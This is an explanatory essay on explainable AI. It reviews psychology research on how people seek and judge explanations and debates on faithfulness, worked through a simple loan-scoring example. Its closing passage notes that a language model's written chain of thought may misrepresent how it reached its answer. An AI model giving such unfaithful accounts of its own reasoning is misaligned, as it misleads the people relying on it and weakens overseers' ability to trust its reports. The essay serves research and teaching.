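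There is less evidence that exploration helps people understand AI systems than the confident wording suggests. Interactive tools did not improve practitioners' answers in the 2024 experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues. Among the studies Bisra pooled, the two in which people learned from a simulation showed an average benefit of 0.24, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no benefit. People also have to explore well. An applicant who raises the income to 33 and lowers the debt to 10 in one step will see a score of 26 and an approval, and may not realise that either change would have been enough. A designer could reduce this problem by suggesting which input to change next, but people would then explore less freely.

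### Surprise and timing

Hoffman and colleagues argue that people mostly want an explanation when something prompts them to seek one, especially a surprise or a violated expectation. They cite research on curiosity and interviews with people who use or manage AI systems. Some early XAI displays, by contrast, always included a panel of reasons, whether or not anyone wanted them. The researchers' catalogue of triggers has fourteen questions, including "What will it do next?" and "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" Many of these are more about getting a job done than understanding how the system works.

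Mueller and colleagues describe a study by Lamia Alam, one of their co-authors, that supports the point about timing. People used a simulated AI system that diagnosed illnesses, and explanations affected their trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. The study tested only one simulated system, and satisfaction is a poor guide to understanding, but the result counts against giving every output the same explanation.

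A designer could therefore show explanations only when the system does something unusual. The lender might flag an applicant who scores very differently from others with a similar income, since the officer is likely to wonder why. But surprise depends on what the officer expected, which the system can't observe directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest letting users request explanations when they need them, which avoids having to guess what will surprise them.

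But people can be wrong without being surprised. Suppose a clerk types an applicant's debt as 14 instead of 10. With an income of 30 and no missed payments, the score drops from 30 to 18, and the lender refuses the loan. An officer who already had doubts about this applicant won't be surprised by the refusal, so they won't ask for the reason or discover the error. The illusion of explanatory depth makes this worse, because people who think they understand a system have little reason to ask about it. Surprise is a good guide to when people will welcome an explanation, but some checks are necessary even when no one is surprised.

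### Changing what people already believe

People usually come to an explanation with ideas of their own. Both lists borrow two terms from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget: assimilation, which means fitting new information into existing ideas, and accommodation, which means changing those ideas. Mueller and colleagues argue that explaining involves both, so designers should not treat it as just delivering facts.

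A loan officer may believe that any missed payment leads to refusal. The attribution for the refused applicant gives the missed payment a share of −10, one of the two largest. This is correct, but the officer can assimilate it without giving up the false belief. A more useful explanation would show the officer an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, who scores 80 − 36 − 10 = 34 and gets the loan. That case contradicts the belief, so the officer has to change the belief or explain the case away.

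The 1994 study of blood circulation gives some support to this account. Chi and colleagues tracked how the pupils' mental models changed as well as how many questions they answered. One pupil read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise and concluded that it must be like a wall keeping the blood on the two sides from mixing. This wasn't in the text, and it rules out an old and common misconception that blood seeps through. All the pupils who explained the most ended up with a correct model of the circulation, while many of the others did not. But the researchers identified these pupils by how much they had explained, so ability or motivation could account for some of the difference.

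Mueller and colleagues also suggest that an explanation can reorganise someone's knowledge faster than trial and error, with very little feedback. This is plausible for the lender, where an officer might need to watch dozens of decisions to guess that approval starts at 20, but could learn it from one sentence.

To choose the right case or sentence, the designer has to know what the user currently believes. Hoffman and colleagues want XAI systems to try to identify this, as intelligent tutors do, but admit that it may be a lot to ask of developers. A less demanding option is to study a group of users in advance. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, did this for a system that detects fake online reviews. They interviewed ten people about how they judge whether a review is genuine, and found that they look for signs such as personal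 detail and a coherent story. The researchers then had a large language model write explanations in those terms. When 166 people compared these with highlighted words, the written explanations did better on measures including understandability, satisfaction and trust.

Naveed and colleagues do not claim that their method is superior in general, and they warn that it is not directly comparable with word highlighting. The study also measured people's impressions of the explanations, and an explanation in familiar terms will tend to make a good impression but may do less to correct mistakes. If people wrongly believe that fake reviews lack personal detail, an explanation that appeals to personal detail will leave the belief intact, whether or not the detector relied on it. Starting from what users believe is sensible, but a designer who stops there has only helped them assimilate new information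 into their existing beliefs.

### Trust that rises and falls

Trust in a system keeps changing, which the revised model of explanation allows for. Hoffman and colleagues add that people at work feel a mixture of trust and mistrust, some of each justified and some not. Mueller and colleagues cite experiments by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray on a simulated industrial process, in which a machine's errors could reduce people's trust in it even when the errors did not harm its overall performance.

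Justified mistrust is therefore as good a result as justified trust. The loan officer can safely trust the lender's arithmetic but should be more suspicious of the record of missed payments if the credit agency sometimes confuses people who have the same name. If an explanation raised the officer's trust in both, only the added trust in the arithmetic would be justified. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that people may come to trust and rely on a system simply because they have received more information about it.

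The principle is hard to dispute as a description because almost any pattern of trust would fit it. It is more useful as a reason to keep measuring trust after the training session. But repeated questionnaires show only that trust has changed. To judge whether the change was justified, evaluators also need to know how often the system is right and in which cases it tends to fail.

### Explanations that people ignore

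The 2021 list rests on the assumption that people make a motivated effort to understand a system. The 2023 list is more cautious. Its first principle comes with the concession that some users don't care how a system works and want to get on with their task, and its seventh is that people do not necessarily engage with explanations. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment on nutrition in which people made better decisions when they saw an explanation but not the recommendation it supported, apparently because they had to think for themselves.

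The conditions of the education experiments qualify the case for self-explanation. Somebody asked the learners to explain, often waited for an answer and sometimes paid them. A loan officer with forty applications to process before lunch has no such encouragement, and may click past a prompt that works in a classroom.

Why do people seek some explanations and skip others? Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, propose an answer based on a general theory of information-seeking by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein. People weigh up three kinds of value before they look for information:

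- Instrumental value is whether it will help them act or decide. The refused applicant may want to know which change would secure the loan.
- Hedonic value is how it will make them feel. The same applicant may leave the letter unopened because they expect bad news.
- Cognitive value is whether it will improve their understanding of something they care about. An officer may want to know why two similar applicants received different decisions.

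Each of these values can be positive, negative or zero, so a person may seek an explanation, avoid it or be indifferent to it. People also misjudge the values. Someone who overestimates their control over events may keep asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, even though no answer would help them change it. Someone who assumes the system is usually right sees no point in asking. A user of a financial planning assistant may skip the section on its limitations because reading it would make them anxious. People who have used a system for weeks may think they already know how it works, which is another example of the illusion of explanatory depth.

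Beretta and Rinzivillo expect the problem to be worst with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that explains every step could overwhelm the person supervising it and make oversight worse. They ask whether it is best to explain before the agent acts, when the person can still change the plan, or during the task, when the person can intervene but may lose concentration. An explanation afterwards helps establish who was responsible but comes too late to prevent harm.

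Their position paper reports no new data, and its framework would be difficult to test as it stands. Wanting control can make people ask too much, while trusting the system can make them ask too little, so the theory can fit either result unless researchers first measure how strongly each motive affects a particular person. The framework does help designers ask what a given user would expect to gain from reading an explanation, which is a more precise question than whether one is available.

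Beretta and Rinzivillo conclude that designers should make explanations that people will seek. This could go wrong if designers treat how often people seek explanations as a measure of how much they need them. The officer who is most confident in the lender's formula is the least likely to open an explanation and may have the most to learn from one. The lender might do better to require that officer to predict the decision before seeing it on a small sample of applications, even though this would take longer.

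## Principles about what an explanation should say

People may still learn the wrong thing from a well-timed explanation. The two lists by psychologists from the DARPA programme have only one principle about content, which is to use differences and contrasts. Miller's survey covers more of the research on content, including which causes, and how many, people mention when they explain something.

### Contrast and the choice of foil

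Suppose the refused loan applicant asks, "Why did you turn me down?" They could be comparing their application with either of two that were approved. One is their own from last year, when they had the same income and the same missed payment on file but less debt. The other is from a neighbour with the same income and debt but no missed payment.

| Foil | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score | What differs from the refused application |
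|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant last year | 30 | 10 | 1 | 20 | Debt |
| The neighbour | 30 | 12 | 0 | 24 | Missed payment |

The debt explains the difference if the foil (the case used for comparison) is last year's application, and the missed payment explains it if the foil is the neighbour's. Income explains neither difference. But the feature attribution, which is measured from the average applicant, is the same in both cases and gives income one of the two largest shares.

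Miller takes the names for these questions from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. A T-contrast compares a thing with itself at another time, and an O-contrast compares it with another thing. In a P-contrast, someone asks why a thing has one property rather than another, such as why the lender refused this application rather than approving it. A P-contrast has no real second case, so somebody has to invent one, and for this applicant at least three single changes would have led to approval. The other two contrasts give a definite answer here because they use a real application with known values for comparison.

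The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for answering such questions is to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a man who opens a window. "Because he was hot" is a poor explanation if the listener wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, the applicant and the neighbour both have high debt, so "your debt is high" can't explain why the lender treated them differently.

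Attribution methods can follow Lipton's rule if they use the foil as the baseline. Measured from last year's application, debt has a share of −6 and the other inputs have 0. Measured from the neighbour's application, the missed payment has −10 and the others have 0. People often just ask "Why?" without naming a foil, so a system could ask which one they have in mind. Otherwise, Miller suggests comparing the case with a normal one, so that a patient diagnosed with glaucoma sees how they differ from typical people without it. For the lender, a normal case would be roughly the average applicant. The standard attribution is therefore a reasonable guess only until someone names a foil.

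Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people explain by contrast. Miller reports a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a category. The explainers focused on features that distinguished the categories, while the describers mentioned more features overall. But Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. They think people sometimes ask because they are curious how a fact fits into the world, and then want the whole chain of causes. An engineer new to the lender might ask about a refusal for this reason.

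Hoffman and colleagues add that contrasts may only be useful to people who already know how the system typically behaves. They also discuss the objection that counterfactuals explain little because they provide no causal model, and reply that these show users how to explore, especially near the boundary between two outcomes. This defends a series of counterfactuals better than it defends a single one, which leaves out most of the formula.

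### Which causes people cite

People rarely expect an explanation to list every cause. Miller describes a few-paragraph story by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a man who dies when a truck hits his car. A diagram of the story contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, but anyone explaining the death would mention only one or two.

Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine being the man's relatives and complete a sentence beginning "If only". When he had taken an unusual route home, people tended to wish he had taken the normal one. When he had taken the normal route but left early, they tended to focus on his leaving early. They picked out whatever was abnormal, which was not simply the least probable event in the story. Participants who instead imagined being relatives of the teenager driving the truck more often changed something the teenager had done.

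Miller reports similar experiments on timing and control:

- **Recent causes.** Participants played a teacher choosing exam questions. Those who believed the students had already studied chose easier questions than those who believed the studying was still to come. The researchers concluded that people expect more blame for whatever happens last.
- **Controllable causes.** A man comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she dies. He had stopped at a bar, and three things outside his control, such as heavy traffic, had also delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly wished away the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

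These preferences conflict in the loan case. The missed payment is the abnormal cause, since the average applicant has none. The debt is the more recent cause, because the missed payment was already on file last year. Either could count as the controllable cause, since the applicant could have paid on time but can now change only the debt.

The experiments on control concern what someone should have done, which is close to blame. In another study that Miller describes, two people each take a pen, leaving none, but only one of them was allowed to. Participants rated the person who broke the rule as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage as the other person. A lender that selected causes this way might tell applicants what they did wrong when they wanted to know what to do next.

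Miller also recommends a formal measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern, partly because programmers can implement it. A cause's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this cause would alter the outcome. For our applicant, a large enough change to any one of the three inputs brings approval, so N is 0 for each and all three have a responsibility of 1, which gives no reason to choose one over another.

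The responsibility measure does distinguish between causes for a poorer applicant, who has an income of 25, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, and scores 50 − 36 − 10 = 4. Removing the missed payment raises the score only to 14, which is still too low. It would change the decision only if something else changed too, such as the debt, so the missed payment has a responsibility of 1/2. Debt keeps a responsibility of 1, because cutting it to 6 would be enough by itself. But the measure counts paying off half the debt as one change, the same as correcting a clerical error.

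US credit rules limit which causes a lender can choose to cite. As quoted in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), they require a creditor to "disclose the principal reasons for denying an application" and to describe accurately the factors it scored. Lenders can still select causes, but they must select them by what mattered in the decision. A lender could not leave out low income just because low incomes are common and make an uninteresting explanation.

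### Simple explanations and likely ones

Probability matters less to people's judgements of explanations than one might expect. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam. The teacher's reply that most students scored about 50% may be true, but it won't satisfy the student, who wants a cause. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) showed in four experiments that people also sometimes prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one.

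The participants, all students, played doctors on a planet of 750 aliens. One alien had two symptoms, which could be explained by a single disease that caused both or by two diseases that each caused one. Participants chose the explanation they found most satisfying. In the first experiment, 96% of those who had no information about how common the diseases were chose the single disease. This choice could be sensible, since one disease is more probable than two if all three are about equally common.

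The second experiment told 144 participants how many aliens had each disease, so they no longer had to guess how common each one was. In the most extreme version, 50 of the 750 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, 610 had the second disease and 620 had the third. If the second and third occur independently, about 610 × 620 / 750 ≈ 504 aliens have both, so the two-disease explanation is about ten times as probable as the one-disease explanation. A third experiment, with 108 participants, replaced the numbers with pictures of individual aliens testing positive or negative.

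| Probability of one disease compared with two | Chose one disease, written figures | Chose one disease, individual cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times as high | 94% | 96% |
| Nine tenths as high | 89% | 59% |
| Half as high | 67% | 56% |
| A tenth as high | 39% | 41% |

The participants did take account of probability, since fewer chose the simple explanation as it became less likely. But as a group, they behaved as if they had initially believed it was about four times as probable as the alternative. If someone starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of one disease and then sees figures that are 2 to 1 against it, multiplying the odds gives 2 to 1 in favour, or 67%, which is the share who chose it in the second experiment. Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain this preference, because the roughly 69% of participants who could solve a problem requiring the same calculation chose the simple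 explanation nearly as often as the rest.

The preference for simple explanations may also have distorted what people remembered. In the third experiment, participants estimated how common each disease was after choosing an explanation. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When it was half as probable as the alternative, people who had chosen it estimated 19% on average, and the others estimated 8%. Lombrozo argues that the choice probably caused the overestimate, because people did not make this error when the simple explanation was likely.

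Lombrozo's fourth experiment tested ways to reduce people's preference for simple explanations. It used a case in which a one-disease explanation was two thirds as probable as a two-disease one. In the second experiment, 61% had chosen the single disease in this case. Only 17% chose it when they also learned that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Asking for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one had less effect, with 46% still choosing the single disease. So people seem to use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they don't have, and mostly stop when they are given it.

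Miller argues that XAI designers should serve this preference for simpler explanations, rather than correct it, when the goal is trust, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better for getting people to act. The preference also has a sound basis, since complicated hypotheses often fit chance patterns in the data.

That argument makes sense for a doctor who has to guess the cause of some symptoms, but the lender has the formula and doesn't need to guess. The poorer applicant has a score of 4. "You were refused because you missed a payment" is simple and would probably satisfy them. But if they got the missed payment removed from their record and applied again, they would score 14 and be refused again. They would also need to reduce the debt to 10 to reach exactly 20. A designer can use simplicity to choose between explanations that are equally accurate and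 useful, but should correct the preference for simplicity when the simple explanation would lead somebody to do the wrong thing. Lombrozo's fourth experiment suggests that one extra sentence may be enough to correct it.

Lombrozo's percentages may also overstate the preference for simple explanations in cases like the lender's. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults in which the preference was strongest when the causes had two independent effects, as with Treda's symptoms. It was modest when two causes together produced one effect, which is closer to the lender's refusal, and it reversed under a third arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, point out that simple explanations are often more probable before the evidence is considered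 but account for that evidence less well, so people have reasons to prefer either simple or complex ones.

Researchers don't agree on what makes an explanation simple. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* favours counting only the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. If the applicant lost their job, and this lowered their income, increased their debt and led to the missed payment, then "you lost your job" is the simplest explanation by this measure. But the lender's formula has no input for job loss, so this explanation would be false as an account of how the system reached its decision, even though it may accurately describe what happened to the applicant.

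### What the listener believes and knows

People more readily accept explanations that fit their existing beliefs. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, built this into a theory of how people read saliency maps. They propose that people expect an AI system to decide as they would, and interpret the map accordingly. Someone who recognises horses by their outline will therefore tend to think that a highlighted horse means the system uses the outline too.

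Coherence makes an explanation easier to accept, but an explanation that clashes with what people believe can be more valuable. Broniatowski discusses a model that predicted risk for pneumonia patients and had learned that asthma lowered it, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that the data made asthma look protective. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered those patients. An explanation that left out asthma because it would seem odd to doctors would have hidden the model's most important fault.

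An explainer should also consider what the listener already knows. The philosopher Paul Grice described four maxims that people follow in cooperative conversation, and the psychologist Denis Hilton applied them to explanations:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

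Miller describes an experiment in which participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone at school, and explained the assault to a partner. They talked more about the circumstances if they thought the partner already knew about George's character, and more about his character if they thought the partner already knew the circumstances. Likewise, a loan officer with the application on the screen can already see that the applicant has a debt of 12, but may need to be told that this is 2 too many.

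Irrelevant information can make people give less weight to the relevant information. In a study by Tetlock and Boettger, participants predicted the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also read irrelevant facts about David, their predictions became less extreme in both cases. Miller calls this the dilution effect. It disappeared in a later study when participants learned that the researchers had picked the facts at random, which suggests that people had assumed the facts were there for a reason. A chart that lists thirty inputs, most of which contributed little to the prediction, could similarly make the two important ones seem less important.

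Leaving things out also affects what people infer. If an applicant assumes that the lender follows Grice's maxims, they will take a letter that mentions only debt to mean that nothing else mattered much. This is harmless if they asked about last year, but misleading if they asked how the lender judged their application as a whole. Designers can't work out from the maxims how much information is "as much as the listener needs", so someone has to find that out for each kind of user.

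Hoffman and colleagues suggest that experts may prefer less detail in an explanation, because they can connect a few main causes themselves, and that non-experts may need more. Designers commonly do the opposite, giving the public a short version and specialists a long one. But extra detail also increases non-experts' cognitive load, the demand on the limited amount a person can hold in mind at once. It would probably help them most to add the missing links between facts, such as "you needed 20 points", before adding more numbers.

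### Gist and verbatim detail

Broniatowski's 2021 report for NIST, the US standards institute, is based on fuzzy-trace theory, a theory of how people remember and use information. It holds that people form several mental representations of the same information at once, including a verbatim representation of the exact detail, such as a score of 14, and a gist, or basic meaning, such as "not quite enough". People generally decide using the least precise representation that still distinguishes the options. They look first for a difference in kind, such as some risk or no risk, then for more or less, and use exact numbers only if neither distinguishes the options.

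In Kintsch's theory of text comprehension, readers build a situation model, a mental representation of what the text describes, partly from the text's statements. In fuzzy-trace theory, by contrast, people form the gist, or essential meaning, alongside the verbatim detail, and often don't derive one from the other. More exact figures in an explanation therefore won't necessarily improve the gist people form.

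Broniatowski distinguishes two terms that computer scientists often use interchangeably. An "explanation" describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an "interpretation" is what the output means to someone with a decision to make. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation might be that its computer has detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. For a rejected rental applicant, the explanation might be a list of coefficients and a total below a threshold, and the interpretation might be that they have no rental history and need to build one.

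People need knowledge to get the gist of a result. Broniatowski gives the example of programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless ones. A program that is right 26.7% of the time can be more useful than one that is right 52.4% of the time. If the two kinds of account are equally common, reversing every answer of the first program would make it right 73.3% of the time, while the second is barely better than tossing a coin. Experts see this quickly, and Broniatowski cites research showing that they rely on gist more than novices do. An engineer looking for a bug still needs to know how the program works. People also differ in how comfortable they are with numbers and how much they enjoy mental effort, so Broniatowski recommends tailoring output to different users.

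In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) have since set out to measure the two qualities separately. This would be useful because a system could do well on one and badly on the other. The lender's full calculation is a perfect explanation in Broniatowski's sense, but many applicants wouldn't know what to do with it.

A designer who writes the gist for other people also makes a value judgement on their behalf. In another of the report's examples, a system estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and suggests the interpretation that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping. Broniatowski acknowledges that an experienced doctor might decide in the same case that it is "better to be safe than sorry". Both are reasonable gists of the same number. The lender could similarly describe a score of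 14 as "close to approval" or "well below our standard", and the applicant might reapply after the first description and give up after the second. Giving the number along with the gist at least lets people disagree with the wording.

### From reasoning errors to explanations

Most of the findings so far describe how people explain things or which explanations they like. In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) start from how people reason and where they go wrong, then ask what kind of explanation would help. Their framework covers both quick, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. Quick thinking can fail because people don't know how often an outcome occurs, or because they look for evidence that supports their first guess (confirmation bias). Slow thinking can fail if people lack knowledge of the field or rely on a badly calibrated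 tool.

The loan officer example shows how a designer might turn such a list into guidelines. An officer who vividly remembers one borrower's default may overestimate the risk in similar applications, so the system could show how many similar borrowers repaid. An officer who has already decided to refuse may notice only the missed payment, so the system could show the reasons for approval as prominently as those against. If an officer trusts the score too much, the system could show how often people who scored just above 20 defaulted. Each display addresses a particular error, which makes it easier to test than a general instruction to be clear.

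Wang and colleagues applied their framework to a diagnostic tool for intensive care and worked on the design with clinicians. This exercise shows that findings from psychology can lead to specific features, but it can't establish that clinicians who use those features make fewer errors. In *Why these Explanations? (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019)*, the same four researchers recommend choosing types of explanation according to the user's reasoning goals.

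Miller suggests that designers can use people's biases to make explanations more natural, while Wang and colleagues treat biases as errors that explanations should reduce. The same finding can therefore support opposite guidelines. If people notice abnormal causes most, one designer explaining a loan decision might put a missed payment first because applicants will expect it, and another might put it last so that the loan officer considers the income and debt properly.

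### When the principles conflict

Simplicity and completeness conflict most clearly. Miller describes a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. A sound explanation is correct about what the system did, and a complete one includes all the underlying causes. People formed the best mental models from explanations that were both sound and complete, but these took more effort. Complete but less sound explanations helped people's mental models more than sound but incomplete ones, though they reduced trust. People liked the sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification.

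This finding seems to conflict with the advice to select one or two causes, since a well-selected explanation is sound but incomplete. The two may be compatible, though. Someone who asks why a lender refused them this year after approving them last year needs one cause, whereas someone trying to predict a recommender's next ten songs needs most of them. Kulesza and colleagues drew three principles from their results: be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm. The researchers give no general rule for how far the third should limit the first two.

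Contrastive explanations have a similar drawback. Broniatowski notes that Mittelstadt and colleagues favour them but warn that they often miss important context. The comparison with the neighbour is accurate, but it leaves out the debt they both have, which the applicant may need to know about. If the neighbour's debt had been slightly higher, at 14, their score would have been 18 and the lender would have refused them too.

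Miller cites experiments by Vasilyeva and colleagues in which people preferred explanations that suited the task they had been given. This suggests that when principles conflict, the choice between them should depend on what the person is trying to do. For an applicant who wants to get a loan next time, an explanation should include every change they need to make and can leave out the rest. The poorer applicant could receive this explanation: "Removing the missed payment from your record would not be enough. You would also need to owe 2,000 less." It names two causes, so it is not the simplest explanation available, and it leaves out the weights. An engineer checking whether the formula treats people fairly would need the weights but not the advice.

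## The case for putting faithfulness to the model first

Anyone can check an explanation of the loan decision against the lender's formula, which has only three weights. Suppose instead that the lender uses a large neural network and writes to an applicant, "You were refused because you owe 2,000 too much." The sentence is short, names a contrast and helps someone who wants to reapply. It may also be false, and nobody could tell by studying how people respond to it. Many machine-learning researchers therefore want an explanation to describe the model accurately before they consider how well it suits its readers.

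### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a developer can use human-written explanations to train a second program to explain a model's decisions. The program learns what people tend to say about such cases, but nothing in its training makes its explanations match the model's computation.

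Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it. Bad reasons would make the judge suspicious, but sensible reasons that don't reflect how the model made the prediction may lead the judge to accept it, even though they would have rejected its real basis.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's judgements cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary." People who don't understand the model can only judge whether the explanation fits what they would expect a sensible model to do. Comparing an explanation with reasons that people wrote in advance has the same problem. People asked to mark what identifies a horse in a photograph would mark the horse, so an accurate heat map of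 the recogniser that relied on a copyright tag would score badly.

Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains its answers about a text by highlighting random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking ones, yet the highlights don't show how the program works. The case is extreme, but any link between how good explanations look and how often the model is right would help users in the same way to some extent.

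This argument rules out asking people for their opinion of an explanation, but not every test with people. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention one in which people predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. The punctuation program could pass that test too, since anyone who knew the right answer to a yes-or-no question could work out the program's answer from the highlights. The test would be harder to pass if people had to predict the model's output for a changed input.

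### Deletion tests

The most common tests of faithfulness leave people out. If a heat map marks the pixels a model relied on, removing those pixels should quickly change the output. A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their importance on the map.
2. Replace the top few with something neutral, such as grey, and record the model's score for its original answer.
3. Repeat with the next few until none are left.
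4. Plot the scores and measure the area under the curve. A small area means that the score fell early, so the map put the right pixels first.

An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the top pixels first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes insertion and deletion tests as common practice and subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single measure.

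It is hard to say what counts as neutral, even for the lender's formula. The refused applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, and scores 14. The table shows how much the score changes when we replace one input.

| Replacement | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 60 | 36 | 10 |
| The average applicant's value | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| The real value plus 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

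Income comes first in the top row, ties for first in the second and comes last in the third. An attribution that passes one version of the test will fail another. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, one group of attribution methods is optimal when inputs are replaced with zero, and a different group is optimal when random noise is added. They also compared more than 15 methods on an image recogniser, using over 2,000 images, and the methods' ranking changed depending on the replacement used. A researcher could therefore choose the replacement that favours their own method.

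Deletion also creates unnatural inputs. A photograph with grey holes is unlike the images the model learned from, so the model's output may change because the picture is strange rather than because it has lost useful information. Picard and colleagues tested existing ways to replace the deleted pixels, and none both removed the information and kept the image natural. Insertion gave more stable rankings, but 80% of its score came from highly unnatural images.

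One remedy, called ROAR, is to retrain the model on images with the pixels already missing, so that it is used to the holes. But the holes can still reveal the answer, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes in describing a later test called ROAD. For example, a horse-shaped hole suggests a horse. ROAD fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining the model. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, these tests often identify different methods as best, and an absurdly wrong heat map called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods on existing measures.

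A deletion test can still raise doubts about a saliency map if removing the highest-ranked pixels does not change the model's output, no matter what replaces them. But it is a poor way to choose between two reasonable methods. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than its model to be unfaithful in some cases, and call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

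### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the measurement problem by using models that need no separate explanation. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong," because a simplified version that always matched the original model would make the original unnecessary. A version that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which.

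A simplified version can match a model's outputs without being faithful to it, because it can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the program depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. An approximation could therefore use race to reproduce the scores of a program that doesn't use it.

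COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found the following model in data from Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if they are 21–23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The two have similar error rates on that data. A defendant can apply the three rules by hand and notice a mistake in their record. If a form has 130 factors, each with an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

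The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. It applies to simplified copies of a model, but an explanation can also be a single true statement. For example, "With a debt of 10, you would have been approved" is true even though it leaves out most of the lender's formula. Anyone who can run a black-box model can check such a statement by entering the changed input.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is most convincing for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. In a project on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and interpretable results helped the team correct errors in the data. But no short list of rules can hold a conversation or write software, so this solution isn't available for language models.

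Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. Researchers had made this claim about attention, a mechanism that language models use to weight words, before experiments cast doubt on it. Whether people can read a model also depends on psychology. Rudin favours models with few terms partly because people can handle only about seven things at once.

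### Explanations as statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) presents a more general version of this view. It argues that the output of an attribution method is a statistic of a complicated function, because the method reduces that function to a few numbers, just as an average reduces a thousand incomes to one. People don't expect an average to resemble a human explanation, but a good statistician can say what question it answers.

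Bordt and colleagues judge explanation methods by whether it is clear which question they answer. Counterfactuals meet this standard, but feature attributions mostly don't, because attribution methods give such different results that they can't all be measuring the same thing. Benchmarks won't show which method is right, just as no benchmark could show that the mean is a better statistic than the median.

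Bordt and colleagues call the similarities between human and algorithmic explanations superficial and advise XAI researchers to look to statistics for guidance. They expect explanations to be useful mainly to experts, because even scientists often misread standard statistics. A loan applicant would be left with little more than counterfactuals, which Bordt and colleagues think people can read without training.

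Their main demand is nevertheless close to what psychologists want, since asking which question a number answers is much like asking for the foil. A designer needs to know both the questions a method can answer, which is where Bordt and colleagues start, and the questions people ask, which is where Miller starts. An explanation is useful only if the method can answer the question the person is asking.

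### When a language model explains itself

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may misrepresent how the model produced the answer, even though it resembles a good human explanation: it uses ordinary words, gives a few selected reasons and leads to a conclusion.

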